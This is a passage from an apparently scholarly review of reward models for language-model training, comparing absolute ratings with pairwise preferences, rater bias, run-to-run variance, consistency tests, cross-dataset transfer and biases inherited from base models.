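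*HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of what goes wrong without absolute judgements. Its best Bradley-Terry model gave the responses in RewardBench scores from −33.5 to 2.65, and a response that scored −15 was equally likely to be a chosen or a rejected one, so a developer can't tell from that score alone whether the response is good. A model trained to predict ratings from 0 to 4 mostly gives scores within that range, and a 3 means "mostly helpful" for any prompt.

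Learning an absolute scale is harder than learning to rank. According to the survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a model that scores responses one at a time needs a scale that is stable across prompts, subjects, styles and levels of difficulty. The survey advises treating the model's scores as relative unless someone has checked their calibration.

### Feedback from users' next messages

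In *WildReward*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) took their absolute judgements from users' replies to chatbot answers in WildChat, a public collection of real conversations. For example, "You calculated the last step wrong" is treated as a negative judgement of the previous answer and "Thanks, this solves it" as a positive one. In a sample of 10,000 replies, about 82% expressed no opinion, 17% were negative and 1% positive.

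The open-weight language model gpt-oss-120b sorted the messages into five categories. Peng and colleagues dropped the neutral category and numbered the rest as explicit rejection (1), error correction (2), positive engagement (3) and explicit satisfaction (4). They counted a neutral message as positive if it closely resembled a nearby message with positive feedback, which added about 12,310 examples. They also corrected the label where a user had complained about a justified refusal. This produced 186,000 graded responses.

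Some of the labels are a language model's judgement rather than a user's. When the user's message is unclear, the labelling instructions allow gpt-oss-120b to judge the answer itself, and to mark a good answer as positive and a poor one as rejected.

To learn from the grades, Peng and colleagues use ordinal regression, which turns each grade into a series of yes-or-no questions. With four grades there are three: is the grade above 1, above 2, above 3? If *P<sub>k</sub>* is the predicted probability that the grade *g* is above *k*, the loss and the final score are

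$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{k=1}^{3}\Big[\mathbf{1}(g>k)\log P_k + \mathbf{1}(g\le k)\log(1-P_k)\Big], \qquad R = 1 + P_1 + P_2 + P_3$$

where **1**(·) is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. *R* is the expected grade, so it always lies between 1 and 4. Unlike ordinary regression, the method does not assume that the step from 1 to 2 is as large as the step from 3 to 4.

Asking the same questions for every prompt fixes a common scale. In the classic version of ordinal regression, the network produces one number *f*, and *P<sub>k</sub>* is σ(*f* − *b<sub>k</sub>*), with thresholds *b<sub>k</sub>* that all prompts share. If the thresholds are −2, 0 and 2, a response with grade 3 and *f* = 1 has a loss of 0.68 and a score of 2.95. Adding 4 to *f* for every response to a prompt would leave the Bradley-Terry loss unchanged. Here it raises this response's *f* to 5, its score to 3.94 and its loss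 to 3.06, so training pushes the offset back down.

### Testing scores across prompts

Benchmarks such as RewardBench compare responses to the same prompt, so Peng and colleagues built a test that compares responses across prompts. It contains 948 WildChat responses held out from training, each labelled positive or negative. They measure performance by ROC-AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen positive response outscores a randomly chosen negative one. It is 1 for perfect separation and 0.5 for guessing.

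The recipe and lock scores from the first section show how ROC-AUC differs from accuracy. The chosen responses scored 4.0 for the recipe and 0.5 for the lock, and the rejected ones scored 3.0 and −1.5, so accuracy within prompts is 100%. But the chosen lock answer scored lower than the rejected recipe. The chosen response therefore scored higher in three of the four possible pairings of a chosen and a rejected response, which gives a ROC-AUC of 0.75. Adding 4 to both lock scores raises the ROC-AUC to 1 without changing the margin within either prompt.

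WildReward did much better on this test than the conventional reward models in the comparison. This is the most direct evidence in this literature that absolute labels make scores comparable, but the test favours WildReward. The test labels come from the same source and nearly the same pipeline as WildReward's training data, although two of the researchers removed complaints that reflected personal taste. A model could also do well without judging the responses, by learning which requests tend to lead to complaints whatever the response and giving those requests low scores. Running the test with the responses removed would show how much of the result comes from the requests alone.

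The results on conventional benchmarks are mixed. The table gives percentages of correct choices for the larger WildReward model and four of the eight models Peng and colleagues compared it with. PPE Human tests agreement with people's choices, and PPE Correctness tests whether a model picks factually correct answers.

| Reward model | RewardBench | RM-Bench: easy | RM-Bench: hard | PPE Human | PPE Correctness | JudgeBench |
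| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| WildReward, 8B | 86.0 | 83.5 | 69.7 | 62.5 | 65.6 | 66.0 |
| ArmoRM, 8B | 90.4 | 80.4 | 55.8 | 60.6 | 60.6 | 59.7 |
| InternLM2, 20B | 90.2 | 79.4 | 62.8 | 61.0 | 63.0 | 64.3 |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron, 70B | 93.9 | 92.2 | 47.8 | 64.2 | 63.2 | 65.8 |
| INF-ORM, 70B | 95.1 | 92.1 | 54.0 | 64.2 | 64.4 | 70.2 |

WildReward scores highest on PPE Correctness and on hard RM-Bench comparisons, where the wrong answer has the more elaborate style. It trails the best model by about nine points on RewardBench and on easy RM-Bench comparisons. Peng and colleagues suggest that real users complain about long, wrong answers, which would train a model not to reward elaborate style.

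They also measured expected calibration error, the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy. After a standard adjustment fitted on half the data, the error was 2.76% for WildReward and 8.81% for ArmoRM. These results don't show whether absolute labels give better calibration than pairs because, as Wang and colleagues note, ArmoRM is itself a regression model.

As a practical test, Peng and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model with DPO, using the highest- and lowest-scoring of eight fresh responses to each prompt as the preference pair. Its average over six benchmarks rose from 58.1 to 62.6, compared with 60.4 when they used ArmoRM's scores. This procedure also uses only the order of responses within a prompt, so the gain doesn't show whether scores for different prompts share a common scale.

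An absolute signal can also introduce its own bias between categories. Users often complain when a chatbot refuses a dangerous request. Peng and colleagues corrected about 572 labels based on such complaints, or 0.3% of the data. Without these corrections, accuracy on RM-Bench pairs where refusing is right fell from 90.4% to 28.5%, while accuracy on harmless requests rose from 72.0% to 97.0%. A common scale built on user satisfaction would have scored good refusals low, a problem similar to the one Ouyang and colleagues set out to fix.

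### A distribution over grades

*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) still uses preference pairs but replaces the single score with a probability for each grade from 1 to 9. The method, OPRM, needs no new output layer. The language model reads the prompt, the response and some grading criteria. OPRM then takes the model's next-token probabilities for the digits 1 to 9 and rescales them to add up to one. The final score is the average grade, weighted by these probabilities.

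The predicted preference is the probability that a grade drawn for the chosen response is higher than one drawn for the rejected response:

$$P(y_c \succ y_r \mid x) = \sum_{s=1}^{9} p(s \mid x,y_c)\sum_{t=1}^{s-1} p(t \mid x,y_r)$$

Suppose the chosen response is equally likely to score 6 or 8, and the rejected one 5 or 7. The chosen response scores higher in three of the four equally likely combinations, so the predicted probability that it is preferred is 75%. Training maximises this probability.

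The Bradley-Terry model is a special case of the continuous version of this idea. In it, the quality of each response is its score plus random noise, drawn independently from a Gumbel distribution (a bell-like curve with a longer right tail) that has the same shape for every response. The difference between two such noise terms follows a logistic distribution, so the probability that the chosen response is better is σ(*r<sub>c</sub>* − *r<sub>r</sub>*). OPRM doesn't fix the shape, so a distribution can be wide where the model is unsure, or have two peaks where raters disagree.

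However, a fixed range of grades does not by itself make scores comparable. If the model assigns a 9 to one response and an 8 to the other with certainty, the predicted preference is 100%, the same as for grades of 2 and 1. Both pairs of grades fit the preference data equally well, so the overall level of the grades must come from elsewhere, probably partly from the language model's earlier training on text, in which an 8 out of 9 already means something good.

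Region flooding tuning gets the rest from extra labels that mark each response as bad (grades 1–3), normal (4–6) or good (7–9). The loss rewards probability placed in the region of grade combinations that match both responses' labels. Within that region a 7 would count as much as a 9, so the method extends the rewarded area to neighbouring combinations, which restores the incentive to move the two responses apart. Pairs without quality labels can stay in the training data.

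To check the absolute scores, experts picked 100 clearly good and 100 clearly bad responses. The plain 32-billion-parameter OPRM generally scored the good ones above 5 and the bad ones below 5, and the model with quality labels scored them closer to 7–9 and 1–3. The labels also reduced calibration error on RewardBench from 10.6% to 5.2%. Both results support the view that absolute labels improve absolute scores. However, the hand-picked sets contain only extremes, and a developer choosing a cut-off for filtering cares most about the responses in the middle.

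The headline gains in ranking, 2.9 to 7.4 points, overstate OPRM's advantage because they come from comparisons with models that differ in size and training data. With the same 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, replacing only the loss with the Bradley-Terry loss lowered accuracy by 1.1 to 2.1 points. Adding quality labels raised scores on PPE Correctness by 1.1 to 2.1 points but slightly lowered the average over four benchmarks for three of the four model sizes. The paper attributes the lower averages to noise in the labels, which an AI system assigned with only simple human correction. When OPRM was trained with careful human labels for role-playing conversations, its top-scoring response was good for 55.8% of questions, compared with 54.1% for plain OPRM and 51.2% for Bradley-Terry.

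### Ratings and preferences for the same answers

Studies that compare ratings with preferences usually use different prompts, responses and raters for each. Wang and colleagues, mostly at the chip company Nvidia, used the same prompts and responses for both. Annotators rated two responses to each prompt on five-point scales for helpfulness and other qualities, then said which was better and whether it was slightly better, better or much better. Most prompts had three to five annotators. Wang and colleagues averaged the three most similar preferences for each prompt and discarded prompts with too much disagreement, which left 7,118 pairs.

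The strength of preference closely followed the difference in helpfulness ratings, with a correlation of 0.90. Preferences still added information, because annotators agreed on a preference in 45.5% of cases where two responses had the same helpfulness rating.

They tried both losses that use preference strength *m*, which is 1, 2 or 3 here. Llama 2's margin loss subtracts *m* from the score difference, and their own scaled loss multiplies the ordinary loss by *m*. If annotators found one response much better (*m* = 3) and the model scores it only 1 point higher, the ordinary loss is 0.31, the scaled loss 0.94 and the margin loss 2.13. If the model scores it 3 points lower, the losses are 3.05, 9.15 and 6.00. The scaled loss therefore penalises bad mistakes most, whereas the margin loss also penalises correct rankings heavily.

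All the models below started from the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. The second column shows models that were first trained to predict helpfulness ratings.

| Loss | RewardBench: preferences only | RewardBench: ratings first, then preferences |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary Bradley-Terry | 91.5 | 92.7 |
| With margin | 91.5 | 93.0 |
| Scaled | 92.7 | 93.7 |

Regression on helpfulness ratings alone scored 93.0, so the best model of each type did about equally well. Using both kinds of label did best, and further adjusting the weights raised the score to 94.1. When Wang and colleagues derived the preferences from the ratings instead of using real ones, the second stage of training scored 92.9, no improvement on regression. This may be why Xie and colleagues, who derived preference strength from ratings, gained so little from the same scaled loss.

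The differences are small, and Wang and colleagues selected among saved versions of each model by RewardBench score, which could account for part of them. Llama-3.1-Nemotron's 94.1 was the highest RewardBench score among more than 140 models on 1 October 2024, but INF-ORM has since reached 95.1. Llama-3.1-Nemotron also gets only 47.8% on hard RM-Bench comparisons, where guessing would give 50%. The OPRM paper reports a second average that leaves out RewardBench because of known contamination, and newer work such as *Calibrated Preference Learning* (2026) tests reward models on RewardBench 2.

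The advice on use has lasted. Wang and colleagues recommend regression models for filtering data with an absolute cut-off, and Bradley-Terry models for reinforcement learning. Their best model illustrates the trade-off. It began with ratings from 0 to 4, and the preference stage improved its rankings, but its final scores went as low as −33.5 and no longer had the meaning of the ratings.

### Disagreement between ratings and rankings

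Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) found in *Peering Through Preferences* that rankings derived from people's ratings often differ from people's direct choices. This suggests that ratings are not simply preferences with an absolute level added. One group of 13 crowdworkers rated responses from 1 to 7, and another group of 13 compared the same responses in pairs, with ties allowed. The ratings and choices disagreed on 59.4% of 500 pairs. When OpenAI's GPT-3.5 judged about 42,000 pairs in both ways, its ratings and choices disagreed on 58%.

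Most of this disagreement involves ties, where one method found two responses equal and the other did not. The two methods favoured opposite responses in 14.2% of the human pairs. But ties do not fully account for the disagreement. Given how often each group declared a tie, unrelated judgements would have agreed on about 33% of the pairs, and the groups agreed on 40.6%. When both groups picked a winner, they picked the same one about two-thirds of the time.

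Some of the human disagreement comes from differences between people. When three crowdworkers had compared a pair of responses, a fourth agreed with them only 62.7% of the time, with half credit for some ties. But differences between people can't explain GPT-3.5's inconsistency, and the more capable GPT-4 still gave conflicting judgements on half of the pairs. Bansal and colleagues found that people attend to different things. In one example, people who rated a dense answer marked it down for not following the instructions, while people who compared it with a duller answer preferred it.

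They trained one reward model on GPT-3.5's ratings and another on its rankings, and used each to pick the best of 64 responses from the language model Alpaca-7B. People then compared the picks with answers from an older OpenAI model. Alpaca's win rate was 33.9% without a reward model, 39.2% with the one trained on ratings and 45.1% with the one trained on rankings. When people instead rated each answer separately, the model trained on rankings lost its advantage, with a gain of 4.3 points against 5 for the model trained on ratings. With 553 test prompts, the gap between those two gains is far too small to be meaningful. The choice of label therefore affects both the reward model and how it scores in evaluation, and a developer who evaluates only by pairwise comparison will tend to favour models trained on comparisons.

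Best-of-64 sampling only compares responses to the same prompt, so the experiment doesn't test comparison across prompts, the one task for which this view says ratings are necessary. Ratings have also done better under other conditions. Wang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.90 after filtering for agreement, but their annotators gave both kinds of judgement in one sitting and may have wanted to be consistent. Pooling many judgements also helps. In *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs* (2025), Bradley-Terry scores computed from many human comparisons had a rank correlation of 0.85 with experts' direct ratings on one dataset. The disagreement on single pairs may therefore be mostly noise around similar averages, though it still determines which response becomes the chosen one when two are nearly equal in quality.

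### Raters who use the scale differently

Raters can also use the same scale differently, so one person's 5 can be another person's 7. In the study by Bansal and colleagues, crowdworkers gave many responses a perfect 7, while GPT-3.5 gave a 7 to fewer than 5% of responses. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), panels of five people judged images. They agreed unanimously on only 5.7% of images when rating them on a five-point scale, but on 42.4% of pairs when comparing them. Part of that gap arises because a comparison had only three possible answers. When the researchers converted the ratings into pairs, agreement beyond chance was 0.306, against 0.373 for direct comparisons, so comparisons keep a modest advantage.

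Differences in strictness between raters matter most when different raters grade different subjects. If strict raters grade all the chemistry answers and lenient ones grade all the recipes, the reward model will learn to score chemistry answers lower than equally good recipes.

Developers can reduce the problem by assigning raters to prompts at random and averaging several ratings. They can also estimate each rater's strictness with *Rasch measurement*, a technique from educational testing that models a rating as the item's level minus the rater's strictness. If one person gives a set of answers 4 and another gives the same answers 3, the method attributes the difference to the raters and corrects for it. *Rating the Raters* (2026) applies this to people and language models judging online comments for hate speech. The scores from people alone and from models alone had a rank correlation of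 0.92 over 5,990 comments.

Rasch measurement works only if raters are linked by shared items, either directly or through other raters. In WildChat, a response normally has one user, so a low score could reflect a harsh user or a bad answer, with no way to tell which. Averaging over many users is the main protection against this, and Peng and colleagues found that, for a fixed amount of data, drawing it from ten times as many users produced a better reward model. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* instead gives the reward model the user's long-term history, which could in principle include how easily that user is pleased.

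Some developers now train on absolute and relative judgements together. The judge model in *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) gives each of two responses a helpfulness score and also ranks them. It earns 4 points for the right ranking, loses points the further its scores are from the reference scores, and loses another 0.5 if its scores and ranking disagree. This penalty makes the judge consistent with itself, but it doesn't resolve conflicts between people's own ratings and choices, so a developer still has to decide which to believe.

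## Whether different data and repeated training give the same rewards

People's ratings of answers can conflict with their choices between the same answers, so a reward model trained on ratings will differ from one trained on choices. Models trained only on choices also differ from each other, sometimes even when developers train twice on the same data. The size of the disagreement depends on how it is measured, because adding a constant to all of a model's scores for a prompt changes some measures of agreement but not others.

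### Four measures of agreement

The simplest measure of consistency between two reward models is the share of preference pairs for which they pick the same winner. When each prompt has many responses, researchers often use a rank correlation within the prompt, such as Kendall's tau. With two responses per prompt, the average tau is twice the share of agreement, minus one. A third measure is the ordinary correlation between the two models' scores over a whole dataset, which also compares responses to different prompts. A fourth is the variance across models of the margin for a given pair.

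As before, one invented model gives the two recipe answers 4.0 and 3.0 and the two answers about the lock 0.5 and −1.5. The table compares it with three others, also invented.

| Second model | Recipe: chosen, rejected | Lock: chosen, rejected | Same winner | Correlation over all scores | Average variance of margins |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Different prompt offsets | 1.0, 0.0 | 4.5, 2.5 | 100% | −0.65 | 0 |
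| Chosen and rejected swapped | 3.0, 4.0 | −1.5, 0.5 | 0% | 0.73 | 5.0 |
| All scores doubled | 8.0, 6.0 | 1.0, −3.0 | 100% | 1.00 | 1.25 |

The first of these models ranks every pair as the original does, with the same margins, yet its scores correlate negatively with the original's. The second reverses every pair, but its scores correlate well with the original's because it gives each prompt the same level as the original. A high correlation over a dataset can therefore come entirely from prompt levels. Offsets don't affect the variance of margins, but scale does, so the third model appears to disagree with the original although it ranks everything identically.

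### Which responses the data contain

Two reward models can differ even if both have unlimited data and perfect training. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, a paper mostly from Google DeepMind, prove that this happens whenever people's preferences do not fit the Bradley-Terry model exactly. The proof assumes that one policy π generates both responses in every pair. For a single prompt, let *P*(*y* ≻ *y*′) be the true share of people who prefer *y* to *y*′. The scores *r* that fit best then satisfy, for every response *y*,

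$$\sum_{y'} \pi(y')\,P(y \succ y') = \sum_{y'} \pi(y')\,\sigma\big(r(y)-r(y')\big)$$

The left side is the true average win rate of *y* against the responses that π generates, and the right side is the win rate that the scores predict. So the best-fitting scores predict each response's average win rate correctly, but they can be wrong about individual pairs. If they are wrong about some pair, a policy that generates one of those two responses more often changes the averages, and the scores must change to match them.

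Suppose 90% of people prefer A to B, 90% prefer B to C and 90% prefer A to C. A 90% preference corresponds to a score difference of 2.2. If A scores 2.2 above B and B scores 2.2 above C, then A scores 4.4 above C, which predicts that 98.8% of people prefer A to C. Only 90% do, so no set of scores fits all three pairs.

| Pairs in the data | Score of A minus score of C |
| --- | --- |
| Only A–B and B–C | 4.4 |
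| All three equally often | 3.3 |
| Only A–C | 2.2 |

With a single policy, the scores only approach those in the first and last rows, as the policy generates B almost always or almost never. The people, their preferences and the order of the responses are the same in every row, but the spread of the scores is twice as large in the first row as in the last.

Careless labels alone can produce such preferences. If 20% of labels are random and the rest always favour the better response, the better response wins 90% of the time, however large the difference in quality.

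The order can change too if majority preferences form a cycle. Munos and colleagues give an example with three people who each rank three responses consistently:

- The first ranks them *y*<sub>3</sub>, *y*<sub>1</sub>, *y*<sub>2</sub>.
- The second ranks them *y*<sub>2</sub>, *y*<sub>3</sub>, *y*<sub>1</sub>.
- The third ranks them *y*<sub>1</sub>, *y*<sub>2</sub>, *y*<sub>3</sub>.

Two of the three prefer *y*<sub>1</sub> to *y*<sub>2</sub>, two prefer *y*<sub>2</sub> to *y*<sub>3</sub>, and two prefer *y*<sub>3</sub> to *y*<sub>1</sub>. If the data contain all three pairs equally often, the best-fitting scores are all equal. If they contain only the first two pairs, *y*<sub>1</sub> scores 1.4 points above *y*<sub>3</sub>, although most of the group prefers *y*<sub>3</sub>.

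Munos and colleagues propose replacing the reward model with a preference model, which takes both responses as input and predicts which one people prefer. It can represent cyclic preferences, and with enough data its prediction for a pair doesn't depend on how often that pair occurs. But it doesn't score responses individually, so a developer can't filter them by a score cut-off.

The theorem does not establish how large the effect is on real data. The margins of Bai and colleagues' helpfulness model closely followed the logistic curve, which suggests that the Bradley-Terry model is a fair approximation for the responses the helpfulness model was trained on. But this check pools many pairs with similar margins, so errors in opposite directions could cancel.

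### Training again on the same data

To judge whether changing the dataset matters, a researcher needs to know how much the scores vary when training is repeated on the same data. Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2024), in *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty*, measured this with ten reward models that they describe as independently trained under identical conditions. The training data was about 50,000 preference pairs from HH-RLHF, UltraFeedback and several other datasets. For each input in the four sections of RewardBench, Banerjee and colleagues calculated the variance of the ten scores for the chosen response and of the ten margins. They put the scores on a scale of about 1 to 20.

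| RewardBench section | Chosen score: mean variance | Chosen score: median variance | Margin: mean variance | Margin: median variance | Share common to both responses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chat | 4.22 | 3.81 | 2.37 | 1.38 | 72% |
| Chat Hard | 4.95 | 4.53 | 0.80 | 0.24 | 92% |
| Safety | 5.56 | 5.14 | 1.56 | 0.85 | 86% |
| Reasoning | 4.71 | 4.44 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 99% |

The last column is calculated from the two columns of means. If the errors in the chosen and rejected scores were independent and equally large, the variance of the margin would be twice the variance of one score. The actual margins vary far less, so most of the variation must raise or lower the scores of both responses to a prompt together. The within-prompt view predicts this because the loss does not constrain each prompt's offset.

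The remaining variance still matters for some pairs. On Chat, the median variance is 1.38, a standard deviation of about 1.2. A pair with an average margin of 1 would then have a margin of about 2.2 in a model one standard deviation above the average and −0.2 in a model one below. The first model predicts that 90% of people prefer the chosen response, and the second predicts 46%.

The very low variance on Reasoning doesn't by itself show that the models' preferences are much more consistent there, as Banerjee and colleagues conclude. The chosen and rejected responses in that section are often nearly identical, and Xie and colleagues found that their hidden states are unusually close together. Any model that computes its score from those hidden states will give such pairs small margins, and small margins have small variances. With a standard deviation of 0.1, ten models would agree on the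 winner if the typical margin were 1, but would often disagree if it were 0.05. The share of pairs on which the ten models pick the same winner would show whether their preferences are more consistent on Reasoning.

The ten models are also not fully independent. Banerjee and colleagues trained one full reward model based on Gemma 2B, froze everything except its output layer, and added nine more output layers. They then trained all ten on the frozen hidden states for half a pass through the data. The models therefore share every feature and differ only in how they weight those features. Full retraining could change the features as well, so in this respect the experiment may understate the variation between runs.

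In another respect, the experiment may overstate the variation. At the learning rate used, each weight in an output layer could move by only about 0.01 during the 2,060 training steps, which is typically about the size of the random starting weights in a layer of this width. Much of the variation may therefore be left over from the random start. Longer training could reduce the part that affects margins, but it would not remove the part that affects only offsets.

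These figures are at best a rough guide to score levels. If Chat and Safety scores varied independently from model to model, the gap between them would have a standard deviation of about 3.0, as large as the 2.9-point gap that Ouyang and colleagues found between helpful and harmless data in a single model. If the two scores rose and fell together, the gap would hardly vary. Banerjee and colleagues do not report how scores on different sections vary together, so a 2.9-point gap could be a stable result or due to chance in one run.

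Bai and colleagues compared reward models trained on two halves of one dataset. They trained policies with reinforcement learning against the first reward model and scored the policies' responses with the second. The two models' scores agreed closely at first, but later in training the second model scored the responses lower than the first did. Reinforcement learning favors responses that the first model scores highly, including some it overrates by accident, which the second model won't necessarily overrate too. Larger reward models diverged less. Bai and colleagues warn that the test can miss mistakes the two models share.

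Reward models may agree more on ordinary responses than on the responses a trained policy will produce. Good responses are also harder to tell apart. Bai and colleagues' final reward model ranked 74% of pairs correctly when the responses came from their initial system, 70% when an earlier reward model had helped select them, and 67% when they came from policies trained with reinforcement learning.

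### Similar questions with different answers

Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *The Trickle-Down Impact of Reward (In-)Consistency on RLHF*, use "consistency" in another sense. They ask whether one reward model can match each instruction with its own answer when two instructions look alike. One example pairs a question about the primary colours in subtractive colour models (cyan, magenta and yellow) with the same question about additive models (red, green and blue).

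The test, called Contrast Instructions, is built automatically from existing datasets. A sentence-embedding model finds pairs of instructions with a cosine similarity between 0.75 and 0.9, which are similar enough to be confused but are not paraphrases. Each instruction comes with the response that people preferred. *Response consistency* is the share of cases in which the reward model, given one instruction, scores that instruction's response above the other instruction's response. *Instruction consistency* is the share of cases in which a response scores higher with its own instruction than with the other one.

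Shen and colleagues used four datasets with human judgements: StackExchange for question answering, WMT for translation, Twitter for paraphrasing and RealSumm for summarising news. They trained a reward model based on the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA for each dataset, and another on a mixture of all four. For the human results, three of the researchers judged 100 examples and took a majority vote.

| Test | StackExchange | WMT | Twitter | RealSumm | Average |
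| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Response consistency: standard training | 50.1 | 56.4 | 60.1 | 47.7 | 53.6 |
| Response consistency: with both remedies | 53.6 | 60.4 | 62.9 | 52.6 | 57.3 |
| Response consistency: people | 81.0 | 89.0 | 83.0 | 78.0 | 82.8 |
| Instruction consistency: standard training | 48.2 | 48.4 | 48.5 | 52.6 | 49.4 |
| Instruction consistency: with both remedies | 53.4 | 53.9 | 52.5 | 56.5 | 54.1 |
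| Instruction consistency: people | 82.1 | 84.3 | 81.2 | 79.2 | 81.7 |

The standard models did hardly better than chance, which is 50%. Training on the mixture didn't help, with averages of 53.0% and 48.8%. Yet the standard models correctly ranked 75.6% of ordinary pairs from the same four datasets.

Instruction consistency deserves less weight than the other half of the test because it compares scores across prompts, and same-prompt training doesn't determine how those scores relate. Suppose a model scores the right answer 2.0 and the wrong one 1.0 for the subtractive question, and 4.0 and 3.0 for the additive question. It ranks the right answer higher for both questions. But the subtractive answer scores 2.0 with its own question and 3.0 with the additive question, where it is wrong, so the model fails on instruction consistency for that answer. If the prompt offsets are arbitrary, we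 would expect a result near 50%.

The poor result on response consistency is a real failure, because the test compares two responses to the same prompt and the offset cancels. In RealSumm, the wrong response can be a summary of a different news story, and the model still preferred it about half the time. This is probably because both responses in a normal training pair address the prompt. Relevance rarely distinguishes the chosen response from the rejected one, so a model can do well in training while making little use of the prompt.

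Shen and colleagues tried two remedies that require no extra training. ConvexDA makes five versions of each training pair by replacing words with synonyms, then trains on one that lies at the edge of the group in embedding space. When scoring a new prompt and response, RewardFusion finds very similar training examples and averages their scores with the new one, giving closer matches more weight. Leaving out ConvexDA lowered response consistency by 1.7 points, and leaving out RewardFusion lowered it by 0.8. RewardFusion may have helped less because averaging scores from different prompts also mixes their offsets.

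Shen and colleagues got better results with a more direct approach, fine-tuning the reward model on examples in the same format as the test. This raised response consistency to 64.2% and instruction consistency to 62.9%, though they acknowledge that the comparison is unfair. Accuracy on ordinary pairs rose by only one point, to 76.6%, so the change would barely have shown on the usual test.

To study the effect on a policy, they trained one LLaMA policy on StackExchange questions with the standard reward model and another with this fine-tuned model. They did not test the two remedies this way. The second policy had higher average grades on MT-Bench, with 3.89 against 3.44 for single-turn questions and 3.18 against 2.39 for longer conversations. People who read answers to 500 test questions rated the second policy's answers more useful, at 57.8% against 50.9%. Relevance and factual accuracy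 barely differed.

The gain in usefulness was statistically significant, but there was only one policy of each kind, and the fine-tuned reward model had also been trained on additional examples. The experiment shows that this extra training helped, but not that it helped by improving consistency. Oddly, relevance, the quality most closely related to matching answers with questions, didn't improve.

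Later reward models still have trouble with this kind of trap. For example, Ouyang and colleagues' ordinary Llama 3 reward model scored little better than chance on RewardBench's Chat Hard section, which includes similar traps.

### From one dataset to another

The clearest failure of transfer is within HH-RLHF. Bai and colleagues found that a reward model trained only on helpfulness comparisons did much worse than chance on harmlessness comparisons, and vice versa. Accuracy well below 50%, the level expected if nothing transferred, means that what the model learned from one kind of comparison led it to favor the responses people rejected in the other.

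In the helpful data, raters tend to choose a reply that engages with the request over one that avoids it. A model that learns this will prefer detailed instructions for picking a neighbour's lock to a refusal, but in the harmless data those instructions are the rejected reply. A model trained only on the harmless data can learn to favour refusals, and will then favour evasive replies even when the user asks for a recipe.

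This can happen even when people agree. The two parts contain different requests, so a single reward model can learn to reward detailed answers about recipes and refusals to help with burglary. The model that Ouyang and colleagues trained on both parts did far better than chance on each. A model trained on only one part fails because it has to extrapolate to prompts that part does not cover. Bai and colleagues also found no apparent loss of reward model accuracy when they combined their data with comparisons of summaries.

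Some judgements transfer well to other datasets. The reward models of Bai and colleagues reached 86% on a separate set of comparisons for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. A later project reported an average human score of 75% on the same set. The models also gave clearly lower scores to harmful chatbot replies in Bot Adversarial Dialogues, which another group had collected from quite different systems. The few confident mistakes on the first set all concerned honesty. In the worst, the model scored a polished but subtly false account of American presidential elections far above an admission of ignorance. People had written this example by hand, while the training pairs contained only text from language models.

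### Comparing open reward models

Developers outside the large companies have published many reward models, trained on overlapping but different data. Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, compared ten that ranked highly on RewardBench. They had each model score every token in its vocabulary as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens in models based on Llama 3 and about 256,000 in those based on Gemma.

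The models' scores for this one prompt differed widely in level and spread, with averages from −30.4 to 16.6 and variances from less than 0.001 to 12.0. Two versions of a 27-billion-parameter model from one developer, both based on Gemma 2, averaged −30.4 and −9.3, so the same cut-off would not work for both.

The models' rankings agreed more closely, though far from perfectly. Christian and colleagues also had the models rank about 7,500 things, people and concepts from the website EloEverything, where visitors had made 1.8 million pairwise choices. The average Kendall's tau between two reward models was 0.55, meaning they put about 78% of pairs in the same order. Five models ranked "Unconditional love" first, another ranked "Sports bra" first, and another *Gödel, Escher, Bach*. All the models had scored well on the same benchmark, so scoring well on it doesn't make two reward models interchangeable.

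The average tau between a model and the website's visitors was only 0.29, meaning they ordered about 65% of pairs the same way. The comparison is a little unfair to the models, because visitors saw pictures and answered a vaguer question. Even so, agreement between models is poor evidence that they are right, because they can all learn the same mistake from their training data. For example, visitors ranked the item "Black people" about 200th, while its average rank among the models was 6,591st. Christian and colleagues suggest that names of minority groups appear more often in rejected responses, because people trying to provoke a model into harmful behaviour often mention them.

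They then found that base model (the language model from which training starts), developer, size and RewardBench rank each predicted which models had similar rankings. When they fitted all four together, RewardBench rank accounted for nearly all of the effect, and the base model's effect did not reach significance. However, a stepwise analysis kept the base model, with a small coefficient.

The four factors are hard to separate among these ten models. The three highest ranked all use the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2, and the next three all use the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, so models close in rank tend to share a base model and size.

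### The influence of the base model

Before running a controlled experiment, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, compared how the same ten models ranked two categories of words. Psychologists distinguish words about *agency*, such as "success" and "freedom", from words about *communion*, such as "love" and "family". Over 27 positive prompts, models based on Llama ranked agency words higher than models based on Gemma did, while the Gemma models ranked communion words higher. Over 27 negative prompts, such as one asking for the worst thing ever, the pattern reversed. The differences were medium-sized, at about 0.4 standard deviations.

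They then trained their own reward models from a 3-billion-parameter Llama and a 2-billion-parameter Gemma, using the same data, settings and Bradley-Terry loss for both. When trained on about 77,000 pairs from the Skywork dataset, the gap between the two models' rankings of the words narrowed during the first few thousand steps, then levelled off about a third of the way through training without closing.

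| What they varied | Effect on the gap between base models |
| --- | --- |
| Source of the data (Skywork or Unified Feedback) | Little difference |
| Number of pairs, from 13,000 to 106,000 | Smaller gap with more pairs |
| About 100,000 pairs, Llama and Gemma | Gap largely gone |
| About 100,000 pairs, Qwen against either | Gap still present |

Two published models from another group, one based on Llama and one on Gemma, still showed a large gap after training on more than 630,000 pairs. Their training loss included an added term that preserves the original model's ability to generate text, and this term may also preserve the original model's biases.

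The difference already exists before any preference training. Christian and colleagues compared the probabilities that the two base models assign to each word as an answer. If *p* is the probability under Gemma and *q* the probability under Llama, they calculate

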